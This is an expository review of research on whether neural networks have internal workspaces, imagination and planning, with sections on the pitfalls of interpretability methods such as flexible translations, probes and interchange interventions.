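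If a workspace has limited room, its contents should compete for it. The researchers tested this with lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present in the workspace at once across all the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole category was present, including words the model had not yet read. When a list switched from animals to colours, most of the animal words disappeared almost immediately.

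In another test, the researchers blended the inputs for two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the model's state changed smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the layers, the state was usually close to that for one country or the other, and it switched sharply between them when the blend crossed a threshold. Neuroscientists call a similar switch in the brain "ignition", and it is one of the main signs they use to identify when information enters the workspace.

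### How widely the contents spread

If the J-space works as a workspace, many processes should be able to use the same content. Replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the correct answer for the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swaps' strength. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. They failed mostly when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, so the model may have been using another representation.

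The connections inside the model support the same conclusion. In the middle layers, the blocks that process each token amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. Some attention heads also seemed to specialise in copying J-space contents from one token to another. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the 1% of middle-layer heads that did this best, the model's success rate at identifying a concept they had planted in its J-space fell from 54% to 9%. Removing the same number of random heads did not lower it. On ordinary text, however, removing the copying heads changed the model's top choice of next token in only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

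Here the component called attention contributes to something like the psychological function. The researchers established this by examining what the heads copy and what happens without them, rather than from the attention weights.

The J-space also affects the model's answers more than its size would suggest. The researchers used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. To check that the J-space itself was responsible, they obtained representations of the intermediate concepts by another method and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part carried only about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 trials. Swapping the much larger outside part changed the answer as intended in 28% of trials,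 and in only 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space contents fixed.

Finally, they removed the ten most active J-space directions at every token, across a band of layers. With the widest band, accuracy on these two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and find answers in a passage. Its performance on mathematics problems also fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because it then had less to hold internally.

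### Responses to the workspace claim

Anthropic published three invited responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the version of the theory that inspired the study, call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". They were particularly impressed that the structure arose in training although nobody had designed it.

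Dehaene and Naccache objected in their first draft that nobody had shown ignition in the model, and the Anthropic team ran the blending experiment partly in response. They also had the reservation that a transformer, within a single pass, lacks the recurrent loops that keep the contents of the brain's workspace active. They think that the sequence of layers, and the model's rereading of its own output, may partly make up for this.

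At their suggestion, the team ran another test that bears directly on attention. The model read a passage that implied a concept without naming it, such as one that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. It was then told either to name the concept or to name something else of the same kind. Removing the concept from the early workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name it when asked, but made the model about five times as likely to name it when told to name something else. Removing the concept from the later workspace layers made the model less likely to name it under either instruction. The early representation therefore seems to help the model override its strongest response, which is hard to explain if J-space contains only words stored for later output.

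The philosopher Patrick Butlin and three co-authors accept that some of the model's representations are privileged, but they are not convinced that these form a unified workspace. They think different contents might become available through separate, largely unrelated mechanisms. They point out that the Jacobian lens finds directions by their effect on future tokens, so we should expect these directions to have unusually large effects inside the model too. The capacity estimate is also uncertain, because the lens can only find concepts that correspond to single tokens. Nobody yet knows how information enters the J-space, so the step in which a priority guides selection remains unexplained.

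Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, finds the evidence for some kind of internal working memory overwhelming, but is less sure about its finer properties. He and two junior researchers repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open-weights model. They had moderate success instructing the model to bring a concept into its J-space, and swapping concepts weakly shifted its reports in the expected direction. Their tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the set-up or because the model was less capable. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so those results do not show that Qwen used the intermediate concept to reach its answer.

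## What internal activity would show that a network imagines?

To imagine something, a network has to construct a situation that its present input does not supply, whereas attention works on information the network has received. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) give the example of a toddler who pauses with a new toy and daydreams about ways to use it. They propose a design for AI systems that might one day learn in this way.

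Suppose the toy is a bucket, and the toddler imagines wearing it as a hat. She represents the bucket on her head although she can see it on the floor. When she imagines nodding, the imagined bucket falls off, because she knows roughly how loose objects behave. She keeps the imagined scene apart from the real one, so she doesn't reach up to take the bucket off. She then uses the result, perhaps by holding the bucket in place when she tries it on. To show that a network imagines, researchers would look for the same four things in its internal activity. The network would represent something absent from its current input, change that representation according to some model of the world, keep it separate from what it perceives, and use the result in what it does next.

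A network can meet some of these conditions without imagining. A network that only remembers an earlier input can keep that content separate from perception and use it. Random activity might resemble the pattern for a bucket, and a network could use that noise to vary its moves, but the activity would not change the way a bucket would. A network that predicts the next frame of a video follows a model of the world, but if it predicts only what is about to happen, it never represents a situation that it could bring about or avoid.

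### Measuring what the sensors do not supply

Absent content is the easiest of these to measure. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, proposed a quantity R for how much a network's internal states M reveal about its environment E beyond what its sensors S reveal:

R = I(E; M | S) = H(E | S) − H(E | M, S)

Here H(E | S) is the uncertainty about the environment that remains for someone who knows only the sensor readings, and H(E | M, S) is what remains for someone who also knows the internal states. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

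Suppose a ball rolls behind one of two screens, left or right with equal probability, and the sensors then register nothing. Someone who knows only the sensor readings has one bit of uncertainty about where the ball is. If an internal unit remembers the side, knowing its state removes all the uncertainty, and R is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the unit is wrong 10% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

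and R is about 0.53. A unit that switches on and off at random gives an R of 0. So does a unit that only copies the sensors, as a camera does, even while the ball is in view.

Marstaller and colleagues applied the measure to a simulated agent that moves left and right along the bottom of a 20-by-20 grid. Blocks fall diagonally, one at a time, and the agent has to catch the small ones and avoid the large ones. Its four sensors have a gap in the middle, so most of their readings could come from either size of block. The agent must compare readings from at least two moments to succeed.

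They controlled the agent with either an artificial neural network or a "Markov brain", a network of small logic gates. Each had ten internal units. The networks evolved over 10,000 simulated generations, in which the more successful ones left more copies of themselves, with random changes. The researchers ran this simulation 200 times for each kind. To calculate R, they described the environment by four yes-or-no facts, such as whether the block was large and whether it was moving to the right.

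On average, R rose as performance improved. Eighteen of the 200 runs produced a Markov brain with a perfect score, while the best neural networks made the right decision in 77 of 80 tests. Final Markov brains with a higher R tended to perform better (correlation 0.55), but the final neural networks showed no clear relationship (−0.10). Even in this simple task, then, R did not predict how well a neural network performed.

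The networks' representations look more like memory than imagination. Their internal states held more information about the environment's state two updates earlier than about its present state, as one would expect if the networks were comparing successive readings.

R can also be high when no unit represents the object in question. Suppose a block starts directly above the agent, and the block and the agent each move one square left or right at random. The sensors register only whether the block is still overhead, and an internal unit records which way the agent moved. Working out which way the block went requires both, so R is 1 bit although the unit records only the agent's own movement. Such cases seem to be common in evolved networks. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018), in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, note that sensors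 and internal states together usually provide more information about the world than one would expect from each separately.

### Does the network use the information?

Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, objects that R does not show whether the information affects behaviour. If a unit stores where the ball went but connects to nothing else, R is still 1 bit, although the agent would act exactly the same without the unit. Albantakis adds that the experimenter must choose in advance which features of the environment to measure, so information that is meaningful to the experimenter need not matter to the network.

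Marstaller and colleagues have some evidence that the Markov brains used the information they stored. As these networks evolved, their moves became harder to predict from the latest sensor readings, which suggests that internal states were guiding them. An experimenter could test this more directly by forcing the unit that stores information about the ball into its opposite state and checking whether the agent then goes to the wrong screen.

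Changing one stored fact is harder when the information is spread out. In the later study, Hintze and colleagues compared Markov brains with two kinds of recurrent neural network that had evolved to do a similar task perfectly. The Markov brains kept facts about the block's size, position and direction in a few units each, while the neural networks spread them over nearly all their units. To change one fact in such a network, an experimenter would have to alter a pattern across many units without disturbing the other facts.

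Even if an experimenter could show that the network used the information, R would have a more basic limitation for studying imagination, because it measures information about the actual environment. Suppose an agent works out what it would do if the ball were behind the left screen, wherever the ball really is. The unit that represents the imagined ball carries no information about the real one, so R is 0, as it is for noise. Marstaller and colleagues say that information about imagined worlds does not count towards R. One could replace E with the situation that someone has asked the network to imagine, but then a network that merely remembered the request might score as well as one that constructed the situation.

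### Agents with imagination built in

Imagined content is easier to recognize in a network designed to imagine. An early example is I2A, the "imagination-augmented agent" that Guez and colleagues compared with their Sokoban agent. I2A simulates possible futures and uses a summary of them to help choose its next move.

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, used a related design to study how people and animals plan. Their agent, a recurrent network with 100 units, searches a 4-by-4 maze for a hidden reward. After finding it, the agent has to return to the same place from random starting points as often as it can within 20 seconds. At each step it can either move, which takes 400 milliseconds of simulated time, or run a "rollout", an imagined walk of up to eight moves, which takes 120 milliseconds.

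During a rollout, the network chooses an imagined action, and a model it learned in training predicts where that action would lead. The network then chooses its next imagined action from the predicted position. The rollout ends after eight actions, or earlier if the imagined path reaches the place where the model predicts the goal to be. The network then receives the list of imagined actions, and whether they reached the goal, through separate input channels. This design guarantees that the imagined content is absent from the agent's surroundings, follows a model and stays separate from perception.

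The agent had to learn in training when to run rollouts and how to use the results. To test whether it used them, the researchers made it run a fixed number of rollouts just after it had first found the reward. The more rollouts it ran, up to at least 15, the fewer moves it needed to return to the reward. The benefit was much smaller when they cut the feedback from the rollouts but let the network run for the same number of rounds. This control separates the effect of the rollouts from the effect of extra computation, which the Sokoban test could not do because it only gave the agent more thinking time. The agent also became more likely to take the first step of a rollout if that rollout reached the goal, and less likely if it missed.

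The agent ran rollouts on about 30% of its steps, mostly when it was far from the goal or at the start of a new trial. The researchers also had 94 people play the game, and people tended to pause longer in situations where the agent was more likely to run a rollout. But the correlation was weak, at 0.19, and fell to 0.07 after the researchers controlled for distance to the goal.

### Replay in the brains of rats

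The researchers chose this form of rollout partly because something similar happens in rats. Neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, become active when a rat is at particular places. When the rat stands still, these neurons sometimes fire in the order they would if it were walking through the maze. Neuroscientists call this replay.

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar reanalysed recordings of 187 to 333 neurons at a time from rats that had to keep returning to a "home" location. Both the home location and the walls changed between sessions. The researchers trained a decoder to read a rat's position from its neurons while it was moving, then applied the decoder to activity from when the rat was standing still. The decoded paths crossed walls less often than expected by chance and passed through the home location more often. When a path reached home without crossing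 a wall, the rat's first move was more likely to match the path's. They found no significant effect of this kind on trials where the rat did not know where the reward was.

This matches the agent's behaviour, but it does not show that replay guides the rat. A rat might replay the route home because it is already about to go there. The researchers therefore looked at successive replays during a single pause, before the rat had moved. The third replay reached home significantly more often than the first, as expected if each replay improves the next. But they acknowledge that a rat may be less likely to replay again after a successful replay, which could contribute to this pattern. With the agent, they could rule out that explanation by drawing a second, unused rollout each time and measuring how often those succeeded, but nobody can do this with a rat.

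The decoder also shows why researchers need to look for activity that separates imagination from perception. It reads real and replayed positions from the same neurons, so its output alone doesn't distinguish them. The researchers could tell because they knew that the rat was standing still. If a network reuses the same units for real and imagined situations, it presumably needs another signal to distinguish them, and finding that signal would be part of the evidence that it imagines.

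### The spacetime attractor

A network could also keep imagined positions apart from real ones by storing them in different units. Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026) propose that the brain does this in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, and call their model a "spacetime attractor". An attractor is a stable state that draws in nearby states. In this model, each unit represents a particular place after a particular number of moves, so one stable state can represent a whole future path.

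The connections contain a map of the maze. Units for neighbouring places excite each other if they are one move apart in time, and units for different places at the same time inhibit each other. The network also receives its present position and the reward that will be available at each place at each future time. Roughly, the activity of the unit for place i after δ moves settles at a level proportional to

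e^(reward input) × support from δ − 1 × support from δ + 1

where the support comes from units for places that the agent could come from or go to next.

For example, the agent might be on square 1 of a corridor of three squares, with a reward due on square 3 after two moves. Among the units for the time after one move, the unit for square 2 receives support from both the earlier and the later time, because the agent can get there from square 1 and go on to square 3. The unit for square 1 gets no support from the later time, because square 3 is two moves away, and the unit for square 3 gets none from the earlier time for the same reason. The unit for square 2 therefore becomes active, although the input contains no reward there and the agent has never been told to go there. The network settles on all the steps together, whereas the agent with rollouts imagines one walk at a time.

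Jensen, Doohan and colleagues compared their model, the spacetime attractor, with two simpler ones. One stores a single value for each place, and the other stores how often the agent can expect to visit each place. Only the spacetime attractor could reliably intercept a moving goal, because the simpler models didn't distinguish when the agent would be somewhere. The researchers acknowledge that part of this advantage comes from representing place and time together, and that one could extend the simpler methods in the same way.

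### What trained networks learned

The design described so far was built by hand, like the agent with rollouts. A more informative experiment tested whether ordinary training would produce anything similar. The researchers trained five recurrent networks, each with 800 units, to choose the best next move in a 4-by-4 maze. Every place had a different random reward at every moment, so each network had to weigh immediate rewards against later ones over six moves. It received the rewards only before its first move. Training corrected only its choice of the next move and did not require it to represent anything further ahead.

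Linear probes could read where the agent would be at each later time, even when its current position was missing from the probes' training data. A probe trained at one point in a trial to read the position two moves ahead also worked at other points. The network therefore seems to reserve part of its state for "two moves from now" and to shift the plan along as the agent moves. Penalties on activity and on large weights had encouraged an efficient solution.

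The researchers then examined the connections between the parts of the state that represent successive moves. Their correlation with the layout of the network's own maze was 0.91, compared with 0.72 for other mazes. The second figure is high presumably because mazes on the same grid share many connections. In networks trained with a new maze on every trial, the effective connections changed to fit the current maze, because information about a wall suppressed the activity that represented walking through it.

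In another experiment, the researchers gave the trained network a problem with two good paths, one slightly better than the other. The network settled on the better path and stayed on it after a weak disturbance. When they strongly stimulated the activity for a single place on the other path, the network switched to representing that whole path, including steps they had not stimulated. After the stimulation ended, the trained network returned to the better path, whereas the hand-built network stayed on the other. The switch is good evidence that what the network represents follows a model of the maze, because noise in one place would not normally activate a connected route. However, the test measured only the path the network represented, not the moves that followed.

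Networks trained with a fixed or moving goal did not reliably learn to represent the future in this way, and they also failed when given the task with changing rewards. Networks with fewer than about 300 units neither developed the representation nor performed well on that task. A network may therefore need both a demanding task and enough units to learn to represent its future step by step.

### The reviewers' reservations

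The journal eLife published two reviews alongside *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*. One reviewer doubted that the networks were really attractors, because they ran only briefly relative to how slowly their units change. The other asked whether the represented paths would persist without continuing input. Results from the trained networks provide a partial answer, since probes could still read the future positions after the reward input ended, but only over a few moves. The journal's editors also found it unclear whether the dynamics had the defining features of attractors.

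The more serious objection to a claim about imagination, raised by the first reviewer, is that the reward inputs may already contain most of the plan and the network merely processes it. This is partly right, because the inputs are labelled by place and future time, so the network does not have to work out when each reward will be available. But they don't specify a route. The highest rewards at two successive moments may be in opposite corners of the maze, so the network has to construct a path that it can actually follow. Jensen, Doohan and colleagues assume that the true rewards are known and leave open how a brain would estimate them.

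The second reviewer also questioned how specific the result is, since networks trained on tasks of fixed length may develop activity that tracks time anyway. The networks trained on easier goals and the match between the connections and the maze both count against this explanation. The reviewer's concern about scale is harder to answer, because the trained networks planned only six moves ahead in a maze with 16 squares. The hand-built model sometimes found paths of 30 moves in larger mazes, but only without noise and when given the distance to the goal in advance.

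As with these mazes, the Sokoban agent's path channels represent future positions in separate parts of the network. In both cases, however, the imagined content is a route the agent might take. Neither result shows that a network can imagine an unfamiliar object or a scene unrelated to its next moves.

### Imagery in language and vision models

There is little evidence for this broader kind of imagination. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had "orange" in its J-space when told to think about citrus fruit, but representing one word is much less than constructing a scene.

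*Artificial Phantasia* (2025) argues that large language models have mental imagery because they succeed at a task that seems to require it, in which, for example, letters combine to form a picture of an umbrella. It says the models probably don't do this with internal pictures, since they often make mistakes when generating images with several parts. They might recognise the umbrella from a description in words and only then produce a picture of one, so success at the task does not show which process they used.

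Some models that process both images and text are designed to use visual imagination. Before answering a question about an image, they produce "latent tokens", lists of numbers meant to represent intermediate pictures. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that replacing these with uninformative dummy tokens did not change the models' accuracy, so their answers hardly depended on the supposed imagination.

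The latent tokens also seem to contain little of the visual information they should. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) tested Monet, a model whose training encourages its latent tokens to represent the visual details needed for an answer. The researchers wrote 30 multiple-choice questions about other features of the objects in the same image regions. Performance with only the latent tokens was worse than guessing from the text alone.

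*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* offers two explanations for the failure. In most training sets, even ideal intermediate pictures add little to the original image, so the models learn to ignore them. The latent tokens the models produce themselves also differ from the ideal ones and become too similar to one another. If this is right, training on problems where an intermediate picture helps could make a model depend on its latent tokens, provided it also learned to produce them accurately. Replacing them with dummies should then lower its accuracy.

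## Can a function be read into a network that does not have it?

Researchers who looked inside the models with latent tokens found little of the visual imagination the design was meant to produce. But looking inside a network can also lead researchers to see a function it does not have. After listing the steps of planning, they must still decide which numbers in the network correspond to which step. With enough freedom in that decision, they might find planning in almost any network.

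### Putnam's rock

Philosophers faced this problem long before it came up for neural networks. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. John Searle argued that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. If they were right, it would be true but pointless to say that a network runs a planning algorithm, because a rock would run it too.

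Putnam's argument exploits what *Computation in Context* (2024) calls the simple mapping account. On this account, an object implements a machine if we can pair the object's states with the machine's so that the object's changes mirror the machine's. Take a traffic light that repeats green, amber, red, and a rock that lies in a field for six minutes. The rock is never in exactly the same overall physical state twice, because its surroundings keep affecting it slightly. Call its states at successive minutes r1 to r6, and define

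green = r1 or r4

amber = r2 or r5

red = r3 or r6

The rock now goes through green, amber, red, green, amber, red. Other groupings would make it run any other six-step sequence.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that an object must meet much stricter conditions to implement a machine, because the machine's rules also cover what would have happened in other circumstances. If someone had switched the traffic light to amber in the first minute, the light would have turned red next. But if a cloud had cooled the rock in the first minute, the rock would have been in some state that is not on the list, and the pairing doesn't specify what colour that state is or what should follow it.

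Chalmers also saw that this demand is not enough, since an object with a reliable clock and a dial could meet it. Each position of the dial can stand for a different starting state, and each clock reading for the number of steps since the start. The pairing then covers every run of the machine, including runs that never took place. He therefore required the machine's state to have parts, each carried by a separate part of the object, with the right causal relations between them. To implement network A from the ring example, an object would need six parts that each respond to their neighbours as A's units do, which a clock and a dial don't provide.

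Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that such theories still allow one physical system to implement several different complicated machines at once. This result is weaker than Putnam's claim and much less worrying, because it doesn't imply that rocks can plan. But it means that finding one algorithm in a system need not rule out others.

Interventions on a neural network are the kind of test Chalmers asked for. The experimenter puts the network into a state it would not otherwise have been in and checks whether the right steps follow. Causal abstraction requires a match under interventions, so one might expect it to be safe from Putnam's argument.

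### Translations that contain the algorithm

Attributing an algorithm to a network is safe only if we limit how a researcher may translate the network's states into the algorithm's variables. The simplest translation gives each variable its own units. A linear translation may first rotate the axes, as researchers had to do for the network that compared two pairs of objects. The definition of causal abstraction permits far more complicated translations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if we allow any translation that is one-to-one within each layer, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task, provided that the test only swaps values that arise from real inputs.

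The proof also requires several conditions that large networks probably come close to meeting. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Different inputs must produce different states in every layer, and for each possible output, every layer must have a state that leads to it. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

Network B, which looks up the agent's move in a list of 25 cases, shows how such a match can arise. A researcher can declare that the unit for "goal at 2, no wall" means that activity takes one tick to reach square 1 and three to reach square 5, and can do the same for the other 24 units. To change the first number to "never", the researcher switches on the unit for "goal at 2, wall on 1" instead. B then turns towards square 5, which is the move the search algorithm would produce. The two match even though B does not search,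 because the researcher worked out all the distances beforehand and put them into the translation.

Sutter and colleagues showed that a computer can learn translations of this kind. For the task with two pairs of objects, a flexible translation made the algorithm match more than 80% of swaps in a network with random weights, where guessing should give about 50%. They then tested a task in which a model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Their algorithm for this task has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. It perfectly fitted untrained Pythia models of every size they tested, though none of these models could do the task. The largest, with 410 million parameters, began to succeed only after about 3,000 training steps, but with the most complicated translation the algorithm fitted it almost perfectly from the start.

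With a linear translation, the fit rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. This suggests that linear translations reveal more about the model, but Sutter and colleagues admit they cannot justify the intuition formally. Even a linear translation sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may also have learned part of the task. A flexible translation failed when they tested it on names absent from its training. A translation that merely stores the answers should fail this way, so testing on new inputs is a useful check.

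In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues respond by defining implementation relative to a class of allowed translations. They illustrate the difficulty with a small circuit for the task with two pairs. One unit records whether the first pair matches, and another computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No unit records whether the second pair matches, but we can work this out by checking whether the two units agree. The circuit therefore implements, in a roundabout sense, an algorithm that compares each pair separately. However, to change only the result for the first pair, an experimenter has to replace the second unit's rule. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that we cannot infer where the network represents each variable from exact agreement under interventions.

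Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that even unrestricted translations show implementation, because such translations in principle give an experimenter full control. But they don't think every such claim explains much. We usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. If a child solves the task with faces and shapes by comparing each pair, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows, as long as they can tell up from down. We can expect this only if the variables are "native to how the system works", and a translation fitted to the faces alone gives no reason to expect it.

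Their minimal notion of implementation is too generous for questions about planning, because it would count network B as searching. A better standard would require the translation to be much simpler than the process it is supposed to reveal, to work on new inputs, and to fail on untrained networks. A simple translation need not always be linear. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences and stored the symbols in a clearly non-linear way, though they knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model.

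The Sokoban evidence does well by this standard, because the smallest probes were too simple to find routes themselves, and many of the path channels could be read without training a probe.

### Many explanations of one small network

Several explanations can pass the same tests even when the translations are simple. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. This function can be built from simpler logical operations in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to compute "first but not second" and "second but not first" separately, then check whether either is true.

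The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search exhaustively. They tried every circuit they could make by removing units and connections, and found 85 that still gave all the right answers. They then looked for ways to read the units in each circuit as logical operations, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. In a separate search, they started from two candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to find where the network might carry them out. Across the two algorithms, they found 159 placements that passed every intervention, with at least one for each algorithm.

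As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. A larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

There are so many interpretations partly because "exclusive or" has only four basic inputs, so an interpretation has few cases to match. Networks trained on several logical operations at once had fewer interpretations, at least up to four operations. The count of 85 circuits also relies on a weak test, because a part of the network that could compute "exclusive or" alone may not be the part that computes it when the whole network runs. The 159 placements are more troubling because they passed the causal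 test that researchers often use on larger models.

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets us predict and control the network. Another is to make the tests stricter. Choosing the smallest circuit isn't enough, because very different circuits may be nearly the same size. It helps more to disturb the parts an explanation leaves out and check that they have no effect. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared over thirty measures of whether an explanation is valid, using ten systems whose correct explanations are known. Most of the measures do not disturb the omitted parts. Interchange intervention accuracy detected only two of six faults they had deliberately built into explanations. A measure that also disturbed the omitted parts detected all six, though they acknowledge that a sufficiently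 contrived translation could still pass.

Researchers might also compare explanations at a coarser level, using representations instead of circuits. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), the number of possible circuits grows very rapidly with a network's depth, but the number of possible representations grows only quadratically.

Whether the remaining explanations are a problem depends on the question. Two accounts of the Sokoban agent could assign the same route to different channels, and both would still be consistent with the claim that it plans if they included a route formed before the agent moves. An equally good account with no route would cast doubt on that claim.

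### Probes that learn the task

A simpler problem is that a probe can learn to work out the answer itself from whatever the network's state contains. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this, called a control task. Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech from a language model's internal state. In the control task, the experimenter gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The model cannot have learned the labels, so a probe that succeeds must have memorised them.

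The difference between the two accuracies is called selectivity. A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 70% on random labels has a selectivity of 27 points. If it scored 97% on both, its accuracy would be almost no evidence of what the model learned. A probe trained on all 25 cases of network B would score 100% on both the number of ticks and any random labels, so its selectivity would be zero.

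This check limits what a probe can memorise, but it doesn't settle how powerful a probe should be. A very simple probe may miss information that the network uses, and a powerful one may compute the answer itself. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers never resolved this trade-off for probes, and that it now arises again for interventions that use flexible translations.

Even a selective probe may find information that has little effect on the output, as with the probes that predicted which animal a language model would introduce in a story. Researchers therefore still need interventions to test whether the information affects the output.

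### Interventions that create their own effects

Even interchange interventions, which use only values from real inputs, can give misleading results, because combining values from two real states may create a state that no input produces.

Suppose a network has two units, a and b, and its output is simply the value of b. Unit a is 1 for red objects and −1 for blue ones, but connects to nothing. Unit b is 0 for every real input. The colour therefore never affects the output. Now an experimenter decides that the network stores colour along the diagonal direction (1, 1), and swaps the part of the state that lies along it. A blue object gives the state (−1, 0) and a red one gives (1, 0). Replacing the diagonal part of the first with that of the second gives

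(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The output changes from 0 to 1 because the swap has carried a difference from a unit that has no effect into one that is normally inactive, so the network only appears to use colour. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described this problem in 2023 as an "interpretability illusion", and the normally inactive route is called a dormant pathway.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation found in this way still lets researchers predict and manipulate the network. Méloux and colleagues observe that the two sides had different aims. Wu's reply is reasonable if the aim is to steer a model, but it isn't enough to establish whether the model plans, because planning has to occur when nobody is interfering.

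In the example, the experimenter could uncover the mistake by changing a and b separately. Changing a has no effect, and b never varies on real inputs. In a large network, the experimenter can check whether the altered states resemble those the network normally enters, and whether smaller changes have similar effects. When Hanna and Ameisen multiplied planning features by five, they may well have pushed the model outside its usual range. Their result is more convincing because setting the same features to zero made the correct "an" less likely, which suggests the model had been relying on them.

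### The microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely and that powered many early home computers and game consoles. They simulated it transistor by transistor while it ran three video games, including *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*. They could record every transistor and disable any of them.

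Disabling certain transistors stopped one game but not the others. These transistors belong to circuits for general operations such as addition, and a game may fail without one of them because of how that game happens to use the operation. A neuroscientist who found a similar result in a brain might still conclude that those parts specialise in that behaviour. Some transistors also responded strongly to the brightness of the pixel just displayed, although they had no special role in producing brightness. The analyses found plenty of structure in the data but did not recover how the chip processes information.

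The study is a warning for research on neural networks. Jonas and Kording had the complete access that makes artificial networks attractive to study, but being able to record and alter everything is not enough without a good idea of which variables and steps to look for. The study also shows that removing a part and watching a task fail is weak evidence of what the part does. When Taufeeque and colleagues wiped the Sokoban agent's path channels, the fall in its success rate did not by itself show that those channels held plans. The stronger evidence came from reading particular routes in the channels, predicting how the weights would extend those routes, and changing the routes in specific ways.

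Researchers have since used the chip to test better methods. Méloux, Pimentel and their colleagues included it among their ten systems and matched its transistors both to logic gates and to programmers' instructions. Given the correct match, their measure accepted the true explanations and rejected deliberately damaged ones. So researchers can reliably test an explanation of the chip once someone has proposed it. But this is little evidence of how easily they could have found the explanation without the engineers' knowledge of the design, which nobody has for a trained network.

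### Steps that nobody thought to look for

People usually take the steps they test for from human psychology or from programs they already know. If a network performs the function in some other way, it may fail their tests. Researchers looked for a value attached to each plan in the Sokoban agent and didn't find one, and only later discovered that routes compete by suppressing one another. Similarly, tests based on school arithmetic would have missed the parallel calculations Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add two numbers.

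In both cases, researchers made progress by examining the network's components before settling on an explanation. They can use such exploration to propose the steps of a process, then test those steps on new inputs with predictions fixed in advance. A failed test counts against the proposed process, but not against every process that might count as planning.

Researchers who compared networks directly with brains would still need to propose steps. Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, in *Modern Alchemy*, criticise researchers who infer what networks and brains have in common from correlations or similar structure. Europeans who tried to copy Chinese porcelain succeeded when their product had the relevant properties of the original. Computation is different, because machines with very different structures can run the same program. A network could therefore plan even if its activity did not resemble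 a brain's, and a resemblance would not show that it plans.

Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, proposes a way to test which algorithm a network has learned without finding the steps. A network that learns to turn 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10 might double the input and add two, add one and double the sum, or recall four memorised answers. Morrison suggests telling these apart by how quickly the network learns a new mapping. Each algorithm has adjustable numbers, and a network should learn faster when fewer of them have to change.

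| What the network does now | Changes needed for 4x + 2 | Changes needed for 4x + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x + 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2(x + 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Four memorised answers | 4 | 4 |

Morrison trained two networks of the same design from different random starting weights. After both had learned the original mapping, the first was faster at learning mappings like 4x + 4, and the second was faster at learning mappings like 4x + 2. By his definition, the first does not implement 2x + 2 but may implement 2(x + 1), and the reverse holds for the second.

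The first network's result is more persuasive than the second's. To learn 4x + 4, a network has to raise its four outputs by 4, 6, 8 and 10, but to learn 4x + 2 it has to raise them by only 2, 4, 6 and 8. A network might therefore learn 4x + 2 faster just because it is closer to its existing outputs. That can't explain why the first network learned the more distant mapping faster. However, Morrison's short paper illustrates the idea with only these two networks.

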